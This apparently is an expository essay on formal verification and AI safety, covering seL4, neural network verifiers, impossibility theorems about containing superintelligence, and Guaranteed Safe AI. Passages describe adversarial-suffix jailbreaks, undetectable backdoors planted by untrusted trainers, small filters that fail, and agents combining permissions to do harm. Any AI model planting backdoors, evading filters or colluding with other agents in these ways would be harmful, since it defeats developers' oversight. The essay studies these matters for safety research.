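From 2012 the US defence research agency DARPA tested such methods against attackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). *DARPA's HACMS Program*, by Fisher, who started the programme, describes how researchers tried their tools on a small quadcopter before specialists applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A professional "Red Team" attacked the vehicles at the start and again as the work progressed.

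In one trial, attackers who already controlled one part of the helicopter's computer had six weeks to reach the systems that flew it, and they failed. By May 2016 they had not broken into anything the programme had produced, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention, and invited attendees to attack it. *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*, the kernel team's own account, reports that nobody succeeded.

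These attacks are better evidence than the same number of hours of ordinary flying, because skilled people were looking for the weakest place. But most of the software on the vehicles had no proof of correctness. The designers ran the untrusted parts in compartments and relied on seL4 to keep them there, so the attackers could do what they liked inside one compartment without reaching the flight controls. This works when the goal is to keep programs separate, but it would not help if the danger came from a program doing its permitted job badly.

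### The dispute over program verification

Long before seL4, some computer scientists argued that proving programs correct was a mistake. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), observed that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and that nobody would do this for a long, dull proof about a payroll program. They also thought that real programs change too often, and have specifications too complicated, to be verified. In the 1977 conference version, they had written that verification, as many in the field understood it, was "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

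The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and only experience can show how it will behave. A proof is therefore about a model of the machine and cannot guarantee what the machine will do. The article caused a furious exchange in the journal, and ten computer scientists signed a letter condemning the editors for publishing it.

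Leslie Lamport replied to De Millo and his colleagues in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, arguing that they had set up a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic idea of verification held only by its most naive supporters. The seL4 developers later answered the critics more fully in practice. A computer checks their proof, so it does not need a community of readers. They concede Fetzer's point, accepting that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to check these by other means. With the proof, people have to check a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines that might contain a mistake.

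Fetzer was right about the logic, but his argument also applies to every calculation about a bridge, and engineers still find those calculations useful. In practice, it matters where faults occur in systems that people have proved correct. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random programs to look for compilers that translated them wrongly. They found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found a few, all in parts that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed these, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no more wrong translations. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. These were in the specifications, the verification tools and the code connecting the verified part to the rest of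 the machine, and none was in the proved protocols.

The proofs removed faults from the parts they covered, and most of the remaining faults were in the assumptions. A proof can be worth trusting without human readers, contrary to what De Millo and his colleagues argued, but people still need to read the specification because no program can check whether it matches what people meant.

### Proofs written by AI

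Their point about cost held up better until about 2025. People can use AI-written proofs without trusting the AI, because a proof assistant rejects any proof with a false step. A model that is often wrong can therefore be useful if it is sometimes right.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the seL4 proof a model could write. The best earlier result came from GPT-4, which proved about 27 percent of 340 theorems from the project. Their much smaller model, with 7 billion weights, proved 51.67 percent of a different set of 660. Because the sets differ, the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers also gave their model the relevant definitions and previously proved results, which the original team had to come up with. The theorems it failed to prove may well include those that took people longest.

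General-purpose coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code by themselves, have since gone further. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) applied an agent to parts of Linux. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (February 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a correctness proof for one stage of a compiler from scratch. The researchers gave advice and reviewed the result but wrote none of the proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) reported that an off-the-shelf agent given whole theorems to prove worked better than the specialized systems built around earlier models. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (October 2026), agents made programs faster while proving that the changes were correct.

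Progress is uneven. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) still used a seL4 theorem that experts prove in three steps as an example of what was difficult for existing language models. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that success in formal mathematics may not carry over to verified code. Donaldson, who had largely given up on proving software correct because testing found more bugs, thinks the models of late 2025 were a turning point. With their help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before. He now expects AI to keep proofs up to date as programs change, which would answer much of the 1979 objection.

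He does not expect it to help as much with specifications, because a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in the statement being proved. If an agent writes both the statement and the proof, it may prove something true but useless, as with the lift that is safe because it never moves. As proofs become easier to produce, people will have more statements to read, and reading them carefully may become most of the work.

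### How to bound the output of a neural network

A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour comes from its weights, so reading its code is little help. A neural network verifier calculates limits on the output for a range of inputs at once.

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

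*a* = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*b* = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose *y* is a steering command that must never exceed 2.2. The quickest way to check this is to calculate the range of each quantity in the network in turn. The sum *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between 0 and 2, so *a* is at most 2. The difference lies between −1 and 1, so *b* is at most 1. Therefore *y* is at most 3, which is too high a limit to prove that *y* never exceeds 2.2. The limit is higher than *y* can actually reach, because *a* reaches 2 only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 and *b* reaches 1 only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0.

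A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. The graph of ReLU has a bend at zero, but between −1 and 1 it never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1) / 2. Using this line in place of *b* gives

*y* ≤ (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) + (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> + 1) / 2 = 1.5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5

The right-hand side is at most 2.5, which is closer but still too high. The verifier then splits the problem at the bend. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>2</sub>, then *b* equals *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, so *y* = 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, which is at most 2. Otherwise *b* is zero and *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is also at most 2. The command therefore never exceeds 2.2 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

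This network needed one split. In a larger network, each unit whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Good verifiers avoid most of the splits by finding tight straight-line limits, but the problem remains extremely hard in the worst case.

### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

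In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified properties of neural networks designed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. There were 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Katz's team wrote ten rules for the networks. One was that a network must not advise that no turn is needed when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The team's tool proved some rules and found inputs that broke others. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

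Each network has about 13,000 weights. Even a complete set of proofs about a network would cover only the advice it gives. Proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how they fly and whether they follow the advice.

Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks, proving that the network had the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

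The entrants vote on which tasks go into the main track, and the tasks have to fit short time limits, so a score of 94 percent doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. One organizer trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make their robustness provable, then ran the winning tool on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

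Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One of these six sorts small photographs into ten categories and is right 83.5 percent of the time. The verifier could guarantee a right answer for only 66 percent of the photographs if every pixel may change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps was right 57.2 percent of the time, and the verifier could guarantee a right answer for 35.5 percent of the photographs.

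The verifiers make mistakes. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another leading tool gave 94 such answers. One cause is that the mathematics assumes exact numbers, while computers round them. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could break a rule on one computer but not on another. Unlike Isabelle, most of these tools do not yet produce a proof that a separate program can check, but the organizers hope to require one eventually.

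### Guarantees from random noise

Another method, randomized smoothing, works for much larger networks because it uses only their outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. To classify a photograph, a computer makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and takes a vote among the network's answers. A small change to the photograph only slightly changes which noisy copies are likely, so the vote cannot change by more than a calculable amount.

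If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning answer gets a share *p* of the votes, the result cannot change within a distance

*R* = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

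Nobody can measure *p* exactly, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, at 99.9 percent confidence *p* could be as low as 0.99993, which limits *R* to about 1.9. A hundred times as many copies would raise that limit only to about 2.4. Cohen and his colleagues guaranteed correct answers under any change up to a distance of 0.5 for 49 percent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Spreading a change of that size evenly over a typical ImageNet picture moves each pixel value by about a third of one brightness step.

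A roughly similar guarantee exists for language. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues studied a real attack, in which someone adds gibberish to the end of a harmful request so that a safety filter will miss it. Their method deletes the last word fragment, then the last two, and so on, and runs the filter on every shortened version. If the gibberish is no longer than the largest number of fragments deleted, one of these versions is the original request. The method is therefore guaranteed to catch the disguised request whenever the filter would have caught the original. The proof doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request itself, for example in Morse code.

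### Proofs about small transformers

Frontier language models are transformers, networks in which each part of a text can draw information from the other parts. Transformers are harder to verify than the ReLU example because they multiply together quantities that both depend on the input. The vision transformers in the 2025 competition had two or three layers, at most 76,000 weights, and an accuracy of about 60 percent. Their designers had kept them small and replaced one standard component with a simpler one.

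In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried to make proofs shorter by first working out how a network does its task. They trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of a few numbers and proved lower limits on how often each was right. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can also check them all. They found that the better they understood the network, the shorter they could make the proof for a given limit. But a proof has to allow for the worst case in each small unexplained part of the calculation, and these allowances added up until the limit was almost useless.

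The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million weights and classifies photographs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a language model whose weights anyone can download, has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many as that network and about 13 million times as many as the vision transformers. Its inputs are also far more varied. There are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible texts of 1,000 word fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. Faster computers will not close this gap by themselves, because splitting into cases can double the work with each additional unit. Closing it would take proofs that grow much more slowly, and the tiny transformers suggest that finding them depends on understanding nearly everything the network does.

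### Estimating rare failures without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in California in 2021, thinks proof may be too strict a goal. Its researchers want to estimate how often a network will fail by studying its structure, even when they cannot prove that the estimate is right.

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano and two colleagues, starts from how mathematicians make estimates. They treat two quantities as independent when they know of no connection between them, and revise the answer if someone points one out. Suppose a model will do something disastrous only when two internal signals are both active, and that one is active on 1 input in 10,000 and the other on 1 in 50,000. Treating the signals as independent gives a first estimate of the failure rate of 1 in 500 million. By the rule of three, confirming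 that rate by testing would take 1.5 billion tests without a failure. If a researcher then notices that both signals respond to questions about medicine, the estimate must rise.

A proof would have to allow for the worst case for every connection it could not rule out, as the proofs about tiny transformers did. ARC's method instead assumes that unknown connections roughly cancel. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the same kind of assumption can lead reactor analysts to miss a flood that disables every generator at once. The method produces a best guess, with no margin unless somebody adds one.

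In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested several methods of estimating how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, would produce a particular word fragment when the true rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One approach modelled the numbers inside the network and calculated how often they would lead to that output. Another searched for inputs that made the output more likely, then corrected for the bias this introduced. Both did better than random testing with the same amount of computation, but searching for inputs did best. The result therefore supports ARC's hope of improving on ordinary testing, but only weakly supports its hope of doing so by analysing the network's structure.

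Even an accurate estimate applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, much as an engineer's risk estimate applies to expected loads. An adversary could still search for the one input in 500 million that causes a failure. Developers might reduce that danger by training the model until the estimate falls, but they would first need a way to recognize the failure.

### No formal statement of "does no harm"

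That last requirement is a problem for every method described here. The image verifiers have a usable specification because changing each pixel slightly should not change what a photograph shows. The same rule would be wrong for language, because removing the word "not" from an instruction is a small change that should make a good assistant respond very differently.

One set of tasks in the 2026 competition comes closer to what people want from a chatbot. It includes a classifier that recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each question in several ways, used a language model to turn the versions into lists of numbers, and drew a box around those numbers. The verifier then tried to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof would cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the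 much larger language model that produces the numbers. Nobody has shown that every way of asking the question falls inside one of the boxes.

Harm is much harder to specify than that question. The same explanation of a poison may help a doctor or a murderer, so whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A formal specification would need to describe those people and events, and nobody has written one. Even if someone did, Rice's theorem would rule out a general method for checking every possible program against it.

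Donaldson's current project, Keystone, which has funding from ARIA, shows how much the two kinds of specification differ. His team wants to verify the software that runs large language models for many users at once. They have an exact specification for this software, because the weights and the preceding text determine a mathematical function that it must compute correctly. If they succeed, users will have good reason to believe that the computer is running the model faithfully, but the model's answers could still be harmful.

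## Theorems that say general proofs of AI safety are impossible

Even if someone wrote a formal specification of harm, no program could read the code and report correctly, for every AI system, whether the system would ever violate that specification. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Most theorems of this kind do not prove that making advanced AI safe is impossible, although some researchers have drawn that conclusion from them.

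### From the halting problem to a safety checker

Rice built on Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always got this right. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

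Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

The proof for safety is short. Take any program P that cannot do harm by itself, because it runs sealed off from the outside world. Then build an agent with two instructions:

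*Run P. When P stops, do harm.*

If P stops, the agent does harm. If P runs forever, the agent never reaches the second instruction and is safe. A checker that was right about every agent would therefore show whether P stops. Since P could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that nobody has yet proved safe or unsafe. The program checks the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, but that doesn't prove the safe will stay shut.

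Running an unsafe program until it does harm confirms that it is unsafe, but no method can eventually confirm the safety of every safe program. Pérez-Acle points out that some duties are even harder to check. If a program must eventually answer every customer, its past answers don't show whether it will answer the next one, and a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer. In general, no method can confirm either that a program fulfils such a duty or that it fails to.

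### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting argument to an AI far more capable than people in almost every field. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy would stop it whenever it was going to harm people and otherwise let it act. They assume that the machine can run any program and can do at least one thing that harms people. It could therefore run the two-instruction agent, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether to stop the machine.

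They quote Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 advice that an AI should never leave its confinement "regardless of circumstances". Yampolskiy has since argued more broadly that nobody can fully verify proofs, software or intelligent agents, because every verifier also needs to be verified, without end. He called this "unverifiability" in 2017. In 2023, he and Mario Brcic published a survey of impossibility results for AI. He regards undecidability as one of several reasons why people could not control a superintelligence indefinitely.

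The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers need to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. The centre added that designers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

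Many AI agents now run programs they have just written. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that for some individual agents, no algorithm can work out which inputs lead to harm. Their example agent passes its input to a sufficiently general software tool and runs a dangerous program if the tool ever returns a result. But a cautious reviewer could reject this agent without knowing which inputs are dangerous, because it includes a step that runs a dangerous program.

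In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that people already run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that these will not start a nuclear war. They thought it was unclear whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they thought computability theory could not answer the question.

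### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky initially hoped that a self-improving AI would prove each rewrite of itself correct before adopting it. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical difficulty with this plan in a MIRI paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

Let T be the agent's proof system, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. The agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It cannot examine the successor's actions one by one, because the point of building a more capable successor is that it will find actions the agent would not have thought of. The agent therefore needs a general argument:

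*The successor will act only if T proves the action safe.*

*If T proves an action safe, the action is safe.*

*Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.*

The argument looks sound, but the agent cannot prove its middle line in T. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that for any statement *S*,

*if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.*

So the agent can prove the middle line for an action only if it can already prove that action safe. To prove the line for all actions, the agent would have to prove every action safe, including the fatal ones. If *S* is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem becomes Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

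The agent could give its successor a weaker proof system, T. If the agent's own system can prove that everything provable in T is true, the agent can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. If the agent starts with a stack of 100 systems, each strong enough to justify the one below, the stack runs out after about 100 generations.

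In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. A reasoner that uses it avoids part of the obstacle because it can come to trust its own later judgements without ever becoming certain of them.

The obstacle is also less serious for people than for the agent. Engineers who trust T for other reasons, such as its long record in mathematics, can have a fixed checker examine every rewrite. They would have no proof in T that T is reliable, but the people who rely on Isabelle for seL4 have no such proof for Isabelle's logic either. The obstacle applies to a kind of AI that nobody has built, since frontier models do not choose their actions by proving them safe.

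### What the proofs about complexity and guardrails establish

Two recent arguments start from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a text *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that no reliable proof system can prove *K*(*x*) > *n* once *n* is large enough. Here *K*(*x*), the complexity of *x*, is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. Suppose a reliable system could prove that some text has a complexity above one million bits. A programmer could write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves this about some text, then prints that text. The program would contain the rules of the proof system, say 10,000 bits,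 and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. This program of roughly 10,020 bits would print a text that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, a single-author preprint, applies this to AI. Here *x* records one interaction, including the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey. Hasan proves that, for large enough *n*, no sound proof system can prove the combined statement

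*x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n*

He also assumes that a large enough share of possible records comply that some compliant records are highly complex. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a certain complexity.

That conclusion does not follow, because only the part about complexity cannot be proved. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay below 50 kilometres an hour, and the record includes a long, irregular sensor log. A checker can read the speed and prove compliance, even though nobody can prove how complex the log is. The same is true of any policy that a computer can check from the record, including precise versions of Hasan's examples, such as minimum stopping distances.

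A better-known result has a similar gap. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

In the December 2025 preprint, Vassilev proves that a checker that verifies statements about forbidden prompts must miss some true ones, such as "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. He concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. But a filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A filter that refuses every prompt is a finite rule, and no prompt can evade it. Perhaps every useful filter lets some forbidden prompt through, but a proof of that would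 have to assume that the filter is useful, which Vassilev's proof does not.

The competition that found so many ways past the safeguards of commercial AI systems is better evidence for Vassilev's worry. His practical advice is sensible and does not depend on the theorem. He wants developers to look constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails after each discovery and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", which is the kind of margin that cryptographers measure in bits.

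### Advice that reaches both sides

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, including Vincent Conitzer, October 2026) proves a narrower result about advice. It opens with two prompts to Claude Opus 5.5. The model declined to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but when the user claimed to be the likely target and asked what to watch out for, it listed tactics that a bully could use just as well.

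They model this as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules, but they may lack the computing power to find their best strategies, and an AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. Three conditions cannot all hold:

- The AI always tells the defender enough to find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to find his.
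- The AI cannot tell the two apart, so anything it tells one is available to the other.

The reason is that in nearly all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and compute anything the defender can. The trade-off is interesting only if the attacker could not find his best strategy without help. That condition depends on an unproved but widely believed conjecture about computation.

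In a simpler game, the players lack information instead of computing power. A treasure is hidden in one of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player keeps it all, and otherwise each gets half. Without advice, each player gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, her average share rises to three quarters, but if it tells both players, her share is half again. In another game, the AI raises the defender's average share from half to three quarters by publicly revealing only some facts, while revealing everything would not help her.

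The theorem also shows which conditions developers could give up. They could vet users so that the AI has some idea whom it is advising, or have it encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. They could also accept somewhat less helpful advice, though Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure to work against this option.

### Hidden backdoors and weak filters

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a dishonest company hired to train a model could plant a backdoor in it, which lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. If secure digital signatures exist, no feasible number of queries to the model would reveal the backdoor. For certain simple training methods, and under a stronger assumption, even someone who inspected all the weights and training data would not find it.

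So a customer cannot, in general, certify by testing that a model from an untrusted supplier withstands adversaries. The theorem does not imply that honest training produces backdoors. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that, for some mathematically simple tasks, the customer can remove a backdoor without finding it.

In 2025, another group that included Goldwasser published a paper on filters that examine a prompt before the model receives it. Companies prefer these filters to be much smaller than the model because they run on every request. The researchers proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model or safeguards built into the model itself, but it gives developers a reason not to rely on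 a small filter alone.

### Accepting only systems that come with a proof

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, but it allows one that always gives an answer and never accepts an unsafe program, as long as it also rejects some safe ones. Programmers use such checkers every day in the many programming languages that have a type checker, which rejects a program unless it can establish that the program never, for example, tries to add a number to a word. It rejects a program containing such an instruction even if the instruction could never run, and the programmer then rewrites the program.

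Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even in the best case, a small error rate would remain when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a checker can be conservative enough that its only errors are rejections of safe machines, which may be expensive but will not kill anyone.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, they propose that developers start with parts that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This method allows infinitely many systems, all of which have the property.

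Their simplest example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If its last step forces every output to lie between 0 and 1, it can never report a probability of 1.3. A more ambitious design could add a separate program, the judge, to check every output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. This would work for any model that always finishes its calculation, but only if the judge rejects everything harmful. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

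They also warn that the guarantee can fail when a developer runs a model in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps choosing its next step. Even if each step finishes, the loop may run forever, and a judge that waits for the final result would never receive one. They propose forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes its safety decidable, at least in principle, but does not make the agent safe.

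Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable list of rules for accepting programs omits some safe program about as long as the list itself. A conservative checker could still be useful, because it only has to accept the safe programs people need. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases mostly came from programs designed to cause trouble. That is encouraging for ordinary software, but less so for programs written by a capable AI trying to get past the checker. The largest networks anyone has verified are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so a checker that required a proof of safe behaviour would currently reject every frontier model.

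In another single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a method like Melo and colleagues' certifies one system at one moment. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide for every possible rewrite whether the system will still be safe. He concludes that only an AI that has stopped changing in any important way can keep its certificate. This conclusion has the same gap as the argument about containment, because a system could adopt only rewrites that come with a proof of safety, and keep changing for as long as it found such rewrites.

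### Possible in principle, too large in practice

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited time and memory. A fixed neural network that accepts inputs of limited size always finishes, so an engineer could in principle check it by trying every input. But *L* bits of input allow 2<sup>*L*</sup> cases, which is far more than anyone could try even for a one-kilobyte prompt.

Melo and colleagues suggest that designers keep the number of cases closer to 2<sup>80</sup>. A billion computers, each checking a billion cases a second, would get through that many in two weeks. But 80 bits, which have 2<sup>80</sup> possible values, hold only ten characters of ordinary text.

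Cleverer methods, like those the neural network verifiers use, can avoid checking most of the cases, but not every time. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rule covers only a program's first *T* steps, a checker that is always right must spend nearly *T* steps on some programs, which is hardly better than running them. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking safety is PSPACE-complete for an agent with limited memory and running time. PSPACE problems can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, but computer scientists believe that the hardest of them take an astronomical amount of time. Both results describe worst cases, which a designer who wants a checkable system can try to avoid.

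Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose one agent may write programs but not run them, and another may run any program it finds in a shared folder but not write any. Neither can do much harm alone, but together they can write and run anything. A company that runs thousands of agents would therefore need a proof that covers how they interact as well as how each one behaves.

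### Would anything short of certainty be enough?

Yampolskiy could accept that conservative checkers, margins and tests reduce the risk and still object, because he thinks any remaining risk is unacceptable if the possible outcome is human extinction. A small error rate also adds up. If an AI makes a billion decisions a second and one in 10<sup>15</sup> is catastrophic, it will make about 32 catastrophic decisions in its first year.

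The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the error rate stays the same and that nobody catches a bad decision in time. For example, if the yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year, the total risk over all future years stays below 1 in 500. Whether developers could reduce the risk that quickly is an empirical question that impossibility theorems do not address.

Critics also object that no technology has met a standard of certainty, not even software with a machine-checked proof. Yampolskiy reasonably replies that people can build a better bridge after one collapses, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. He concludes that people should not build a general superintelligence, and that they can get most of the benefits from narrow AI tools.

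Yampolskiy's conclusion is consistent, but the demand for certainty is not enough to support it. A world without superintelligence also has some risk of extinction, from asteroids, pandemics and wars, and a superintelligence might lower some of those risks. If only certain safety is acceptable, every option fails, including his own. He therefore has to argue that building a superintelligence is much more dangerous than refraining. He believes this, and he may be right, but it is a claim about how large the risk is, and no theorem about undecidability can establish it.

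## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British programme that set out to build it

Yampolskiy would prefer that nobody build a general superintelligence. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would build one but run only versions that come with a proof of safety. They call this in their subtitle "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In 2024 a larger group turned the idea into a general framework, and ARIA began paying researchers to develop it.

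### Machines that refuse to run unproved code

The proposal starts from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the late 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it will satisfy a given specification when run, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Such a proof is easy to check, even though it can be very hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for all of mainstream mathematics that takes only 300 lines of Python. As with other AI-written proofs, nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

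Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this check from programs to machines. Computer chips would run only code whose proof they had checked. A drone, a chip factory or a machine that makes DNA would act only after secure hardware confirmed that the action met its specification. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The plan would fail at every stage, because the design program, the processors, the DNA machine and the drones would each require a proof that the terrorists could not supply.

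The AI itself would generally not be a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are valuable because they learn well, but that ordinary code can carry out a learned method just as efficiently. They would have other AI systems extract the method from the network's weights and rewrite it as code that a computer can verify. They concede that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can explain its own knowledge this way, which some researchers would consider too late. So far, researchers have done something similar only for very small networks.

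Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that no other method will do. Unlike his better-known incompleteness theorem, it states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property of a computer can't be proved, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

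For any exactly described finite system, there is either a proof or a violation. But a violation can exist that nobody can achieve in practice. Trying every key would break AES, for example, but nobody has enough computing power to do it. A proof can also exist but be too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not mean the system is flawed.

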